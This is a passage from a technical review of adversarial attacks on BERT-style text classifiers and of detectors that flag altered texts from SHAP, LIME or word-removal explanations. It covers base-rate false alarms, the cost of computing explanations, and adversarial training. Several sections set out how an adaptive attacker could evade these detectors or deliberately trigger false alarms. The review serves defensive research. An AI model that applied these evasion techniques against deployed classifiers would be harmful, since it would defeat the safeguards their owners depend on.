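GPS had the highest score in four of the six tests and tied for the highest in another. In the last row, its score fell from 0.943 on DeepWordBug, the attack used for training, to 0.649 on BERT-Attack. DeepWordBug misspells words, whereas BERT-Attack replaces them with real words that fit the context, so the detector may have learned to recognise the effects of misspelling. Tuck and Verma instead attribute the drop to the difficulty of training on a weaker attack and detecting a stronger one. But GPS also trained on DeepWordBug when it did well against TextFooler,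 another word-swapping attack, so neither explanation is complete.

*ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to explain in words what looks suspicious about a text and then write a repaired version. It does not use importance scores.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The tests above used roughly equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, but altered texts are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a service receives 100,000 texts and 1 in 1,000 is altered. A detector that catches 90% of altered texts and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones would flag 90 of the 100 altered texts and 4,995 of the 99,900 unaltered ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged texts, or about 1.8%, would be altered.

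In general, if r is the share of texts that are altered, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged texts that are altered is

r·d / [r·d + (1 − r)·f].

The next table shows the result for the same detector at different values of r.

| Altered texts | Flagged texts that are altered |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

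The published detectors raise more false alarms than this. Mosca and colleagues' detector caught 95.2% of altered texts but also flagged 10.5% of unaltered ones. At those rates, if attacks made up 1 in 1,000 texts, only 0.9% of flagged texts would be altered. In Rusert's retest, the same kind of detector wrongly flagged 11% to 15% of ordinary news items, 9% to 20% of IMDb reviews and 23% to 45% of short reviews.

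Mosca and colleagues suggest a more cautious threshold where missed attacks would do great harm, especially if attacks are rare and false alarms matter little. Their most cautious setting catches 98.4% of altered texts but also flags 17.7% of unaltered ones. If 1 in 1,000 texts were altered, the share of flagged texts that are altered would fall to about 0.6%. They report that precision falls only from 92.5% to 91.5%, but these figures appear to average the precision for altered and unaltered texts. Even in their balanced test, the share of flagged texts that were altered must have fallen from about 90% to 85%.

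If 1 in 1,000 texts is altered, a detector that catches 90% of them can wrongly flag only about 0.09% of unaltered texts if half of its flags are to be correct. Most of Mosca and colleagues' test sets contained 250 unaltered texts, far too few to measure such a low rate.

Knowing the attacker's target helps a little. If all the altered news items are aimed at Business and a quarter of ordinary items receive that label, the owner needs to check only the items labelled Business. About 1 in 250 of these are altered. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 1.8% to 6.7%, so reviewers would still have to read about 15 flagged items to find an altered one.

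### The cost of explaining every text

An attacker computes explanations only for the texts they attack, but a defender has to check every text that might be altered. The table gives the number of times each detector runs the classifier, including once on the original text. GPS also needs one backward pass to compute the gradients.

| Detector | 38-word news item | 215-word review |
|---|---|---|
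| Frequency-based | 2 | 2 |
| GPS, 5 words masked | 6 | 6 |
| GPS, 20 words masked | 21 | 21 |
| Word removal | 39 | 216 |
| LIME or sampled Shapley values | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

To check a million news items a day, the word-removal detector would run the classifier 39 million times. If 1 in 1,000 items is altered and the detector catches 90% of those, it would need about 43,000 runs for each altered item it finds. GPS offers a compromise that needs fewer runs, because masking five words gives more than 98% of the performance of masking 50. DeepSHAP doesn't need masked copies.

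However, GPS and DeepSHAP require the model's internals. A company that classifies news with a commercial language model has no more access to them than the attacker does. The company can use the word-removal detector if the provider returns log probabilities, but it must pay for the full prompt with every run.

Explanations are even more expensive for classifiers that already make many predictions per text. One defence classifies many randomly masked copies of a text and takes a majority vote. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, note that this can take 1,000 predictions, so explaining the vote with 1,000 LIME copies would take a million. They instead reuse the predictions from the vote. A word's score is

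α(i) = (1/d) · (share of the copies containing word i that receive the winning label),

where d is the number of words in the text. This adds about 0.03 seconds. Wang and Jia also prove that, within certain limits, if an attacker changes the prediction by altering a few words, the highest-scoring words must include altered ones. The method can help a reviewer find the changes in a suspicious text, but every text has a highest-scoring word, so the ranking alone can't show whether an attack has taken place.

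### Words chosen by SHAP

No published study appears to have tested whether attacks that use SHAP to choose words are easier or harder to detect from explanations than other attacks. Huber and colleagues' detector uses SHAP, but they tested it on the PWWS attack, which ranks words by the effect of hiding and replacing them.

Ranking words by importance could make an attack easier or harder to detect than picking them at random. A good ranking lets the attacker change fewer words than random selection would, so each replacement must have a larger effect and its score may stand out more. But the most important words in an ordinary text already have high scores, so a replacement with a high score in the same place may look normal.

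Mosca and colleagues' results allow a partial comparison between attacks that rank words before changing them (PWWS and TextFooler) and one that searches by random changes and selection (IGA). On IMDb, the detector caught 94.2% of the texts altered by PWWS, 97.3% of those altered by TextFooler and 95.5% of those altered by IGA, so ranking made no clear difference. IGA's F1 score was lower mainly because of false alarms on the unaltered texts in its test set. The attacks also use different replacement words and filters, which could hide an effect of the ranking.

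The way an attack works leaves traces in the text. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) trained simple classifiers on the target model's internal activity to infer how an attack had produced a text. The classifiers distinguished word-level from character-level attacks 75% of the time, and attacks with linguistic constraints from those without 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers didn't compare different ways of choosing words.

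A direct test would keep the texts, replacement words and filters the same and vary only whether the words are ranked by SHAP, by deletion or at random. It would compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, using attacks that change the same number of words. The number of changes has to match because a better ranking usually means fewer changes, which could itself affect detection.

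## How explanation-based detectors fare against an attacker who expects them

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and plans the attack around it. The argument that such an attacker can get past an explanation-based detector has three premises:

1. The detector recognises altered texts by their unusual explanations.
2. The attacker can compute or approximate those explanations.
3. Some changes make the classifier err and preserve the text's correct label, yet leave the explanation looking ordinary.

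If all three are true, the attacker can search for such changes and discard the rest.

### What the detectors react to

Mosca and colleagues applied SHAP to their word-removal detector to see what it had learned. The first few scores in its sorted list had the most influence. Negative scores, which mean that the prediction changes when a word is missing, made the detector more likely to flag the text. So this detector does rely on unusual explanations.

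Part of the pattern, however, arises because the attacks in the test stop as soon as the prediction changes, close to the boundary between two classes. An attacker could keep changing the text beyond that point.

### What the attacker has to compute

An attacker with score access can compute the word-removal scores exactly as the owner does. A 38-word news item takes 39 queries, so checking 100 altered versions takes 3,900. If the detector used LIME with 1,000 copies per text, the same check would take about 100,000 queries, and the result would be only approximate because the owner's random copies differ from the attacker's.

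An attacker who sees only labels can't compute the word-removal scores and would have to estimate them on a substitute model. The attacker would also need a substitute for detectors that use gradients or DeepSHAP, because both require the model's weights. The attacker must also guess the detector's boundary between ordinary and unusual. That may not be hard, since Mosca and colleagues needed only 3,000 reviews to train their detector.

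### What high detection rates leave open

PWWS and TextFooler search only for edits that make the classifier err, so the detection rate for these attacks measures how often a search that ignores the explanation happens to produce an unusual explanation. Testing on several attacks doesn't solve this. *Alert-ME* (2023) tested another explanation-based detector on DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and TextBugger, which edit texts in different ways but all ignore the detector.

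The published detection rates suggest that some altered texts look ordinary. Mosca and colleagues' detector missed 4.8% of the reviews altered by PWWS. If an attacker could produce 20 versions of a review that fool the classifier, each with an independent 4.8% chance of evading the detector, at least one would evade it 63% of the time. At the detector's most cautious setting, which misses 1.6%, the figure would be 28%. These figures are probably too high, because real versions of the same review resemble each other, but a low miss rate for single attempts doesn't guarantee a low miss rate for repeated ones.

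The deletion score also has a known weakness with redundant words. If two replacement words are each enough to produce the wrong label, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both look unimportant, like "dull" and "tedious" in the film review. An attacker who exploits this must change more words than the error alone requires, so requiring the text to stay similar to the original would rule out some cases.

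### The prediction changes and the explanation stays similar

Attacks that fool both a classifier and its explanation were first developed for images. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) points out that these methods don't carry over directly to text, because a slightly shifted word vector may not correspond to any word.

Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) present such an attack for text in *AdvChar*. It changes a few characters to make the classifier err while keeping the explanation close to that of the original text. They tested seven models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLM-R, with three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and gradient-based saliency maps. The attacker sees the predicted label and the explanation, but not the weights. The table gives averages over the seven models, with the success rate as a share of attacked texts.

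| Dataset | Explanation | Success rate | Queries | Characters changed | Confidence in wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SHAP | 64.7% | 21 | 1.9 | 90% |
| SST-2 | Saliency maps | 73.4% | 61 | 2.1 | 90% |
| SST-2 | LIME | 69.6% | 18 | 1.7 | 90% |
| AG's News | SHAP | 53.3% | 41 | 3.7 | 57% |
| AG's News | Saliency maps | 69.0% | 259 | 2.1 | 59% |
| AG's News | LIME | 74.6% | 34 | 1.8 | 82% |

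On Yahoo Answers, success ranged from 45% to 55% with SHAP and from 75% to 81% with LIME. The query counts assume the service supplies the explanation. An attacker who had to compute the LIME explanations would need far more than 18 or 34 queries.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured similarity as the overlap between the explanations of the original and altered texts. They report values from 0.57 to 0.81 on SST-2 and AG's News, which for two lists of ten words means seven to nine in common. TextBugger, which ignores the explanation, scored 0.28 to 0.36 on SST-2, or four to five words in common, and TextFooler was in between.

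This supports the third premise only in part, because similar explanations can still produce different detector results. Suppose a review has the same three most important words, in the same order, before and after an attack. Removing any one of them changes the prediction for the altered review but leaves the predicted class well ahead in the original. Despite this overlap, the word-removal detector would probably flag only the altered review, because it uses the size of the scores and ignores which words they belong to.

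An altered text that resembles the original may even be easier to detect. In Fidel and colleagues' test on images, the signature of a car mislabelled as a cat kept part of the car pattern. Similarly, if a classifier labels a match report as Business and the explanation highlights "goalkeeper" and "penalty", those words are unusual in an explanation for a Business item. A stricter test would compare the altered texts with genuine texts from the class they were wrongly assigned.

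The confidence figures are a greater concern for detection. On SST-2, the models assigned the altered texts to the wrong class with an average confidence of about 90%. Many of these texts were therefore probably not close to the decision boundary, so they may lack one of the signs used to detect standard attacks.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues had two evaluators compare explanations for a random sample of texts and report that the explanations looked highly similar. Checking only whether the highlighted words seem sensible would therefore give a human reviewer no warning, though the reviewer could still notice the error by reading the text and its label.

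The attack also depends on knowing the explanation method. When Abdukhamidov and colleagues designed texts against LIME and examined them with SHAP, the overlap fell as low as 0.12 for BERT and GPT-2 on SST-2. Texts designed against saliency maps did better under LIME, with an overlap of up to 0.62 on the same dataset. An owner can therefore gain some protection by keeping the method secret or using two different methods.

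Much of the attack's success also comes from the type of edit. When the researchers added a step that standardises characters before classification, the success rate on SST-2 was 14% for BERT, 18% for DistilBERT and 22% for GPT-2. Without this step, the average success rates were 75%, 69% and 68%. Standardising characters does not stop attacks that use synonyms.

No published study appears to have tested whether an attacker can evade the SHAP or word-removal detectors by keeping the explanation ordinary. Their vulnerability is an inference from AdvChar, from the texts they already miss, and from the blind spot of deletion scores.

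### The explanation changes and the prediction stays the same

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the prediction. The classifier is still right, but people may stop trusting its explanations, and a detector that relies on them may raise false alarms.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced an attack of this kind called TextExplanationFooler. It replaces words with synonyms to maximise the distance between the old and new importance scores,

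d = 1 − (r + 1)/2,

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated scores and 1 for exactly opposite ones. The predicted class must stay the same. The attacker needs the model's outputs and explanations, but not its gradients.

In one news item, the classifier's confidence in World fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the scores dropped to −0.07. However, one of the "synonym" substitutions replaced Rumsfeld with Clinton, which changed the news itself but not its topic. In a short film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation to 0.18.

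Ivankay and colleagues tested six types of model on five datasets, with saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and attention weights as explanations. In every case, the attack lowered the correlation more than random synonym changes did. They also varied the two steps of the attack separately and found that the choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word to replace. Picking the best synonym for randomly chosen words worked almost as well as the full attack, while ranking the words but picking synonyms at random worked little better than chance.

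The changes also worked on other models and explanation methods, though less effectively. With about 10% of the words changed, some transferred attacks lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random changes did. An attacker may therefore be able to disturb the owner's explanation without knowing exactly which method produces it. These tests covered gradients and attention, so they are more relevant to detectors such as GPS than to those that use LIME or word removal.

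Atmakuri and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on 872 film-review sentences with a RoBERTa classifier. They counted an attack as successful if the label stayed the same but the Integrated Gradients scores changed enough.

| Type of change | Words changed on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different word form | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

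The misspelling figure is hard to interpret because this attack misspelled the most important word. If "gorgeous" is the main reason for a positive prediction and someone misspells it, a faithful explanation should change. The deletion attack removed the least important words and had much less effect.

### How much of LIME's instability is its own

Burger and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 study of LIME by leaving the most important words intact. In one example, they changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" in a patient's description of symptoms. The predicted disease stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

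They also measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text is unchanged. The table shows the share of top words that dropped out of the top group, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

| Texts (average length) | Size of top group | Unchanged text | Random replacements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews (230 tokens) | 5 words | 17% | 19% | 27% |
| Symptom descriptions (29 tokens) | 3 words | 17% | 19% | 29% |
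| Gender-bias sentences (11 tokens) | 2 words | 10% | 25% | 27% |

By this measure, LIME's own sampling could account for about 60% of the instability on the reviews and symptom descriptions, and about 40% on the shortest texts. Measured instead by how far the top words moved in the ranking, the shares are 48% on the reviews, 41% on the symptom descriptions and 27% on the shortest texts. These are rough estimates, because the effects of sampling and of the attack may not be additive. On the shortest texts, random replacements displaced almost as many top words as the attack did.

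More copies make LIME more stable, up to a point. Burger and colleagues used 4,500 copies for reviews, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 1,500 for the short sentences, and they warn that an earlier study with only 500 greatly overestimated the effect of changes to the text. A detector that uses LIME with few copies might likewise mistake LIME's random variation for a sign of tampering.

The attack is slow because the attacker needs a new explanation for each change. Even the 11-token sentences took an average of 189 to 421 seconds each, depending on the model. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that earlier studies of LIME's instability searched for changes much as TextFooler does. This kind of greedy search can miss better combinations, so the figures for the attack are better read as a minimum.

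### Causing false alarms on purpose

Rusert's RedHerring attack directly tests the word-removal detector against an attacker who expects it, but this attacker tries to trigger the detector rather than evade it. The attacker sees probabilities from both the classifier and the detector, and adds words until the detector flags the text while the classifier still labels it correctly. The table shows the share of texts flagged, with the range across three classifiers.

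| Texts | Word removal, before | Word removal, after | Frequency-based, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 11–15% | 35–44% | 61–69% |
| IMDB | 9–20% | 25–40% | 77–91% |
| Short film reviews | 23–45% | 84–94% | 79–94% |

On news and long reviews, the word-removal detector resisted the attack better than the frequency-based one. Rusert suggests this is because the word-removal detector examines every word. On short reviews, both detectors flagged nearly everything.

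The flagged texts have been altered, so calling the flags false alarms is slightly unfair, but they are useless to an owner who wants to find misclassified texts. Three people judged whether an attack was taking place in 40 texts of each kind. Their majority verdict matched the detector's output for 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of those altered by PWWS and 41% of those altered by RedHerring.

Retraining the word-removal detector on RedHerring texts helped little. Under a fresh attack on new short reviews, it correctly left 12–16% of them unflagged, up from 3–11% before retraining.

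A simpler defence worked better. Standard attacks usually leave the classifier less confident, so Rusert ignored an alarm if the classifier's confidence was above about 0.9. For the frequency-based detector on AG's News, this raised the share of RedHerring texts left unflagged from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered the share of PWWS texts caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. The results for word removal were similar but slightly weaker.

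This defence could make evasion easier, though. The owner would ignore alarms about any text that the classifier confidently misclassified, and the classifier's average confidence in the wrong class was about 90% for AdvChar's altered film reviews. Rusert tested the threshold only against PWWS and RedHerring, so it's unclear how many confident errors it would let through.

### Explanations with a guarantee

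One defense against these attacks is to design more stable explanations, but an explanation that never changed would be useless for detection. A useful explanation should stay the same when an edit leaves the prediction unchanged and reveal the altered words when the prediction changes. Wang and Jia note that earlier mathematical guarantees mostly cover attacks that preserve the prediction, while their method, EnsembleSHAP, covers attacks that change it.

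The guarantee applies only to classifiers that take a majority vote over randomly masked copies of a text. If an attacker changes the result of the vote by replacing at most T words, the theorem gives a minimum for how many of those words must be among the e words with the highest scores. This minimum holds however the attacker chooses the replacements, even if they try to preserve the explanation.

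A simplified example shows why. A news item has 40 words, and each masked copy keeps 8 of them. The classifier labels 60% of the copies World and 40% Business, and every word initially appears in the same number of Business copies. To reach a tie, the attacker must switch the label on 10% of all copies from World to Business.

If the attacker replaces one word, only the 20% of copies that contain it can change. Half of those must switch to Business, so the share of them classified as Business rises from 40% to at least 90%. Any other word shares only 7/39, or 18%, of its copies with the replaced word, so its Business share can rise to at most 58%. The replaced word must therefore have the highest score.

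With more replacements, each one can contribute less to the change, and together they affect more of the unaltered words' copies. For the same 40-word item, the theorem gives the lead World needs in the original vote to guarantee that a replaced word scores highest.

| Words replaced | Lead needed in the original vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 percentage points |
| 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 55 |
| 4 | 90 |
| 5 | No lead is large enough |

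These figures assume exact vote shares and equal starting scores. Wang and Jia estimate the shares from 10,000 copies and make the guarantee hold with 99% confidence, which raises the requirements slightly. They find that the guaranteed share of replaced words rises when the explanation lists more words and falls when the attacker is allowed to change more words.

Actual attacks often exceed these limits. To fool the voting classifier, TextFooler changed an average of 2.5 words in SST-2 sentences, 11.0 in AG's News items and 14.3 in IMDB reviews. Wang and Jia had switched off TextFooler's sentence similarity check, and some of the results are barely readable. In one news item, "Chicago Board Options Exchange" became "boodle gameboard alternative Exchange". A stricter attacker would make fewer changes but succeed less often.

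The explanation still helped to find the altered words when the guarantee did not apply. In successfully attacked AG's News items, an average of 4.4 of the ten highest-scoring words were replacements. Removing the top 10% of words changed the prediction for 90.5% of the altered items and 17.5% of the unaltered ones. But TextFooler is not designed to hide its changes, so these results have the same limitation as the detection rates in earlier studies.

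The owner also can't check the guarantee for a suspicious text, because the calculation starts from the original text. The owner can calculate how many texts in a test set are protected, but has to assume that future texts will be similar.

Once the classifier has voted, computing the guarantee takes less than half a second. The voting requires most of the computation. With the default of 1,000 copies per text, a service that classifies a million news items a day would need a billion classifier runs, compared with 39 million for the word-removal detector.

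Voting may also reduce accuracy. On 200 unaltered texts from each dataset, Wang and Jia's classifier was right for 91.0% of AG's News items, 85.5% of IMDB reviews and 79.0% of SST-2 sentences. The ordinary RoBERTa classifier in Atmakuri and colleagues' study reached 94.0% on SST-2. The models differ, but voting could plausibly cause a large loss of accuracy on short texts, because each copy of a 20-word sentence keeps only four words.

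## Retraining on examples found with explanations

Instead of adding a detector, the owner can retrain the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels. This is called adversarial training.

### How adversarial training works on text

The owner attacks their own classifier, gives each altered text the label of its original, adds these texts to the training data and trains the model again. Ideally, the training would find the model parameters θ that minimise

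Σ max L(f_θ(X′), y),

where the sum runs over the training texts X with their correct labels y, the maximum runs over all permitted altered versions X′ of each text, and the loss L measures how wrong the prediction is. Finding the worst version of every text is impractical, so the owner uses the versions that an attack happens to find.

Some methods repeat the attack throughout training because the model's weak points change as it learns. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) note that this is much slower than ordinary training and gives no formal guarantee. The explanation-guided studies below instead generate one batch of altered texts and retrain once, which takes less computation.

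Importance scores could make a batch of retraining examples more useful. If an explanation shows that an irrelevant word caused an error, the classifier's owner can create many training texts that pair the word with the opposite label. Random synonym swaps would include that word only by chance.

### How XAI-Attack finds misleading words

Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-Attack*, start from the classifier's own mistakes. Their method needs only predicted labels and a set of labelled texts that the classifier has not been trained on. It has three steps:

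1. Explain every held-out text that the classifier gets wrong, using LIME or SHAP, and collect the word that most supports the wrong class.
2. Optionally, filter out words that could change a text's true label.
3. Insert each remaining word into held-out texts that the classifier gets right, normally at the beginning, and keep the texts whose prediction changes.

In film reviews, for example, the first step can pick out "like", which suggests a positive opinion as a verb but not in "a film like this one". The step can also pick out "enjoy", which usually indicates praise, so teaching the classifier to ignore that word could do harm.

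Bayer and colleagues tried two filters for such words. The count filter drops a word if it changes the prediction for more than 30% of a class, on the assumption that such a word probably changes the text's meaning. The indicator filter drops a word if it also explains more than 1% of the correct predictions for the class it supports.

For example, the method found that inserting the word "strain" changed the prediction from positive to negative for 1,511 film-review texts. The word appeared in 70 negative and 36 positive training texts, which is only weak evidence of a negative opinion. The classifier gave it far more weight than these counts justify. If the rest of a review made "positive" nine times as likely as "negative", adding "strain" should lower that only to about 4.6 times.

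The count filter would probably have removed "strain". The held-out data for this test was a tenth of the training set, about 6,700 texts, so 1,511 is more than 30% of the positive texts unless over three quarters of the held-out texts were positive. The filter may therefore discard some of the most useful words along with those that really change the meaning.

### Human labels and transfer

For each task, two people labelled 100 original texts and 100 texts altered using LIME with the indicator filter. Their average accuracy fell from 88% on the originals to 75% on the altered texts for film reviews, from 86% to 73% for pairs of questions that may be duplicates, and from 90% to 78% for judging whether a sentence answers a question. On the three remaining sets, which test whether one statement follows from another, accuracy rose on two and fell slightly on the third.

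Bayer and colleagues describe the results for original and altered texts as very similar, but drops of about 12 points on three tasks are probably more than chance. These drops matter for retraining because the altered text keeps its old label. In one example, adding "Java" to the question "What is abstract class and methods?" made it a true duplicate of a question about Java, so training on the pair with its old label, "not duplicate", would teach the classifier a mistake.

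The altered texts, which Bayer and colleagues had created with DistilBERT, also fooled other models. A second DistilBERT trained on the same data classified only 19% of the altered film reviews correctly, compared with 34% for BERT and 62% for RoBERTa. On the question pairs, the figures were 33%, 48% and 77%. This suggests that many of the misleading associations come from the training data rather than one model's quirks, though the alterations must have changed the true label of some texts counted as errors.

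### Results on Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark of altered texts by applying 14 attack methods to five of the language-understanding tasks in the GLUE collection. They had people check the automatically altered texts and rejected about 90% of them, so the benchmark's labels are more reliable than those of unchecked attack output.

Bayer and colleagues retrained DistilBERT with XAI-Attack's examples and tested it on the benchmark's public portion. The table shows accuracy in percent. SST-2 contains film reviews and QQP contains question pairs. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, while RTE and MNLI ask whether one statement follows from another. The two MNLI rows differ in whether the test texts come from the same sources as the training data. In the last two columns, the extra training texts came from BAE and BERT-Attack.

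| Task | No altered texts | LIME, no filter | LIME, indicator filter | SHAP, no filter | BAE | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 32.4 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 39.2 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
| QQP | 55.1 | 78.2 | 73.1 | 56.4 | 74.4 | 61.5 |
| RTE | 58.0 | 80.2 | 64.2 | 46.9 | 54.3 | 55.6 |
| QNLI | 59.5 | 65.5 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| MNLI, matched | 36.4 | 57.9 | 58.7 | 37.2 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
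| MNLI, mismatched | 29.0 | 38.3 | 43.8 | 30.9 | 38.3 | 41.4 |

Without a filter, LIME improved accuracy on every task, while SHAP improved it on four rows and lowered it on two, so the choice of explanation method probably made a difference. Bayer and colleagues found that the words SHAP selected had little to do with the labels.

The test sets are small. According to *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the public portion has 148 film reviews and 78 question pairs. The 23-point gain on question pairs is thus 18 more correct answers, and the gain of nearly 14 points on film reviews is 20 more. LIME without a filter beat BAE by only three question pairs and two film reviews, and tied with it on mismatched MNLI. Even after retraining, the classifier did worse than guessing on the altered film reviews.

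Retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary test data only slightly. In a separate experiment with the indicator filter, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.3% on SST-2, from 58.8% to 57.0% on RTE, from 90.3% to 89.2% on QQP and from 88.1% to 87.1% on QNLI. *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances* (2022) lists 872 texts for SST-2 and 277 pairs for RTE, so the drops on those datasets amount to one text and five pairs.

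Bayer and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts a classifier learns from the training data also work on the ordinary test data. In the SST-2 test data, "strain" appears in three negative texts and no positive ones, so a classifier can't score higher there by no longer relying on the word. This is a sensible reason to test on different data, but three texts are too few to explain much.

### Did the classifier already know the test texts?

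The benchmark is not fully independent of the training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues made most of its texts by altering GLUE's development sets, the labelled data that GLUE sets aside for checking models. Bayer and colleagues used the same development sets to find misleading words, and then trained on those sets. The retrained classifier had therefore been trained on the originals of most of the test texts, with their correct labels.

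The human-written examples are an exception because they don't come from GLUE. In the benchmark's larger hidden portion, they make up 15% of the question pairs, 11% of the film reviews and none of the RTE pairs. The public portion probably has a similar mix.

The comparison model had also trained on the development sets, so the overlap alone doesn't explain the gains. But the retrained model saw many of those texts more often. According to the *XAI-Attack* code page from PEASEC, the research group behind the method, the altered texts are generated beforehand and added to the task's data. Each is a development text with an extra word in front, and one text can appear several times with different added words. This repetition may have helped the classifier memorise the original texts and their labels.

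The RTE results make this explanation more plausible. DistilBERT was correct on less than 60% of ordinary RTE pairs it had not seen, but the version retrained with unfiltered LIME examples was correct on 80% of the altered pairs, which should be harder. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that ChatGPT reached only about 75% on the same public set in early 2023. The public set contains altered versions of only a tenth of the original texts, so its 81 RTE pairs come from about 28 originals. Memorising six more of those originals could account for the whole gain of 18 correct answers.

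Wang, Xu and colleagues tested three other robust training methods on the hidden portion. RoBERTa's average score was between 46.0 and 53.7 with these methods and 50.2 with ordinary training. The gains of 6 to 23 points from adding single words to texts look large by comparison, although the models and test items differ.

A fairer test would find the misleading words in part of the training data, as Bayer and colleagues did for the ordinary tests, and keep the development sets out of training. Another useful control would be to add the same number of unaltered copies of the development texts to the training data. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from repetition rather than from the misleading words.

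### Two narrower tests

Gniewkowski and colleagues retrained BERT on altered Polish Wikipedia articles and attacked it again. Out of 358 test texts, the number of successful synonym attacks fell from six (1.68%) to one (0.28%), and the number of successful letter-deletion attacks fell from 39 (10.89%) to 27 (7.54%). They report no loss of ordinary performance. The large relative drop for synonyms amounts to only five texts, so it could be due to chance.

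They attribute the weaker protection against letter deletion to BERT's tokenizer, because the pieces of a misspelled word may not match any that appeared in training. There are also far more possible misspellings than synonyms. A ten-letter word has 10 versions with one letter missing, 45 with two missing and 120 with three missing, whereas a dictionary may list only a few synonyms.

Gniewkowski and colleagues think OpenChat could be trained in a similar way, but warn that this would be expensive and could make the model worse at other tasks. They suggest that detecting altered texts before they reach a language model may be more efficient.

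Zhu and colleagues retrained a CNN for film reviews with 1,000 examples from LimeAttack. The attack's success rate fell from 38.2% to 35.1%, while the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 80.3% to 81.5%. Their formula suggests that the success rate includes reviews the CNN misclassified before the attack. If so, the higher accuracy accounts for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point fall. The average number of queries rose from 22 to 25, so the attack became only slightly harder.

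They also tested LimeAttack on BERT classifiers with two defences against synonym swaps. A2T trains on examples from a fast word-swapping attack, and ASCC trains the model to resist every mixture of a word's vector and those of its synonyms.

| Texts | No defence | A2T | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 29.2% | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 27.8% | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| SNLI statement pairs | 29.1% | 24.5% | 15.8% |

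Neither defence uses LIME, yet both reduced LimeAttack's success rate by more than training on LimeAttack's own examples did. Because the models differ, this doesn't prove that explanations are unhelpful, but it provides no evidence that they are needed.

### New changes and fresh explanations

Retraining can change which words a classifier relies on. Suppose it learns to ignore "strain" but still relies too heavily on "pedestrian", another word that XAI-Attack found. A test on the old altered texts would show a large improvement, but an attacker who explained the new model's errors would switch to "pedestrian". To test the retrained model convincingly, researchers have to compute new explanations and rerun the whole attack on texts not used for retraining.

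LimeAttack meets the first requirement, because it ranks the words in each text by querying the model under attack. Its modest result of 35.1% is therefore more informative about an attacker who adapts than a larger gain on a fixed set would be. Gniewkowski and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed their averaged word ranking after retraining. If they reused the old ranking, their results may overstate the protection.

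Bayer and colleagues did not rerun XAI-Attack on the retrained classifier. They argue that Adversarial GLUE contains many kinds of alteration, so better results there suggest general robustness. The overlap in texts weakens this otherwise good argument. They also acknowledge that with very few altered examples, the model might unlearn only the particular words it was trained on.

Inserting words in random places instead of at the beginning raised accuracy on altered film reviews from 46.0% to 50.7%, but lowered it in the other five rows of the table. Training on insertions also gives the classifier few examples of rare synonyms, and training on synonyms gives it few examples of misspellings.

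One remedy is to repeat the cycle of attack and training. ANLI, a dataset of statement pairs, was built this way over three rounds. Human writers looked for new errors each time the model had been retrained, and the last round produced the hardest examples. An owner could repeat the cycle using explanations to find the errors, but would have to keep testing for new weaknesses.

None of these studies measured targeted success after retraining. XAI-Attack could be adapted for this, since every misleading word it finds supports a particular wrong class. The owner of a news classifier could collect the words that cause articles to be mislabeled as Business and train against those first. It is unknown whether this would protect against attacks targeting the Business label better than ordinary adversarial training does.

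### Guarantees for a limited number of changes

A different kind of defence guarantees that no permitted change can alter the prediction, however the attacker ranks the words. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define this for synonym swaps. Let S(X) contain every text that can be made from X by replacing any number of words with listed synonyms. The prediction is certified if

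f(X′) = f(X) = y for every X′ in S(X).

There are far too many such texts to test one by one, so their method instead limits how fast the model's output can change. If M_ij is the steepest possible slope of output i with respect to input number j, and a swap changes the inputs by δ, the output changes by at most

Σ M_ij · |δ_j|.

If that is too little to overturn the predicted class's lead, none of the swaps can change the prediction. Training adds a penalty on M to keep the slopes small.

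S-GBT, the 2026 extension, also penalises curvature, the rate at which the slopes change, and adds a term for it to the limit. Adding this positive term can only loosen the limit, although Bouri and colleagues claim that S-GBT gives tighter guarantees. The first sum is sufficient without it because M already covers the steepest slope anywhere in the permitted range. The curvature penalty may still make attacks harder in practice.

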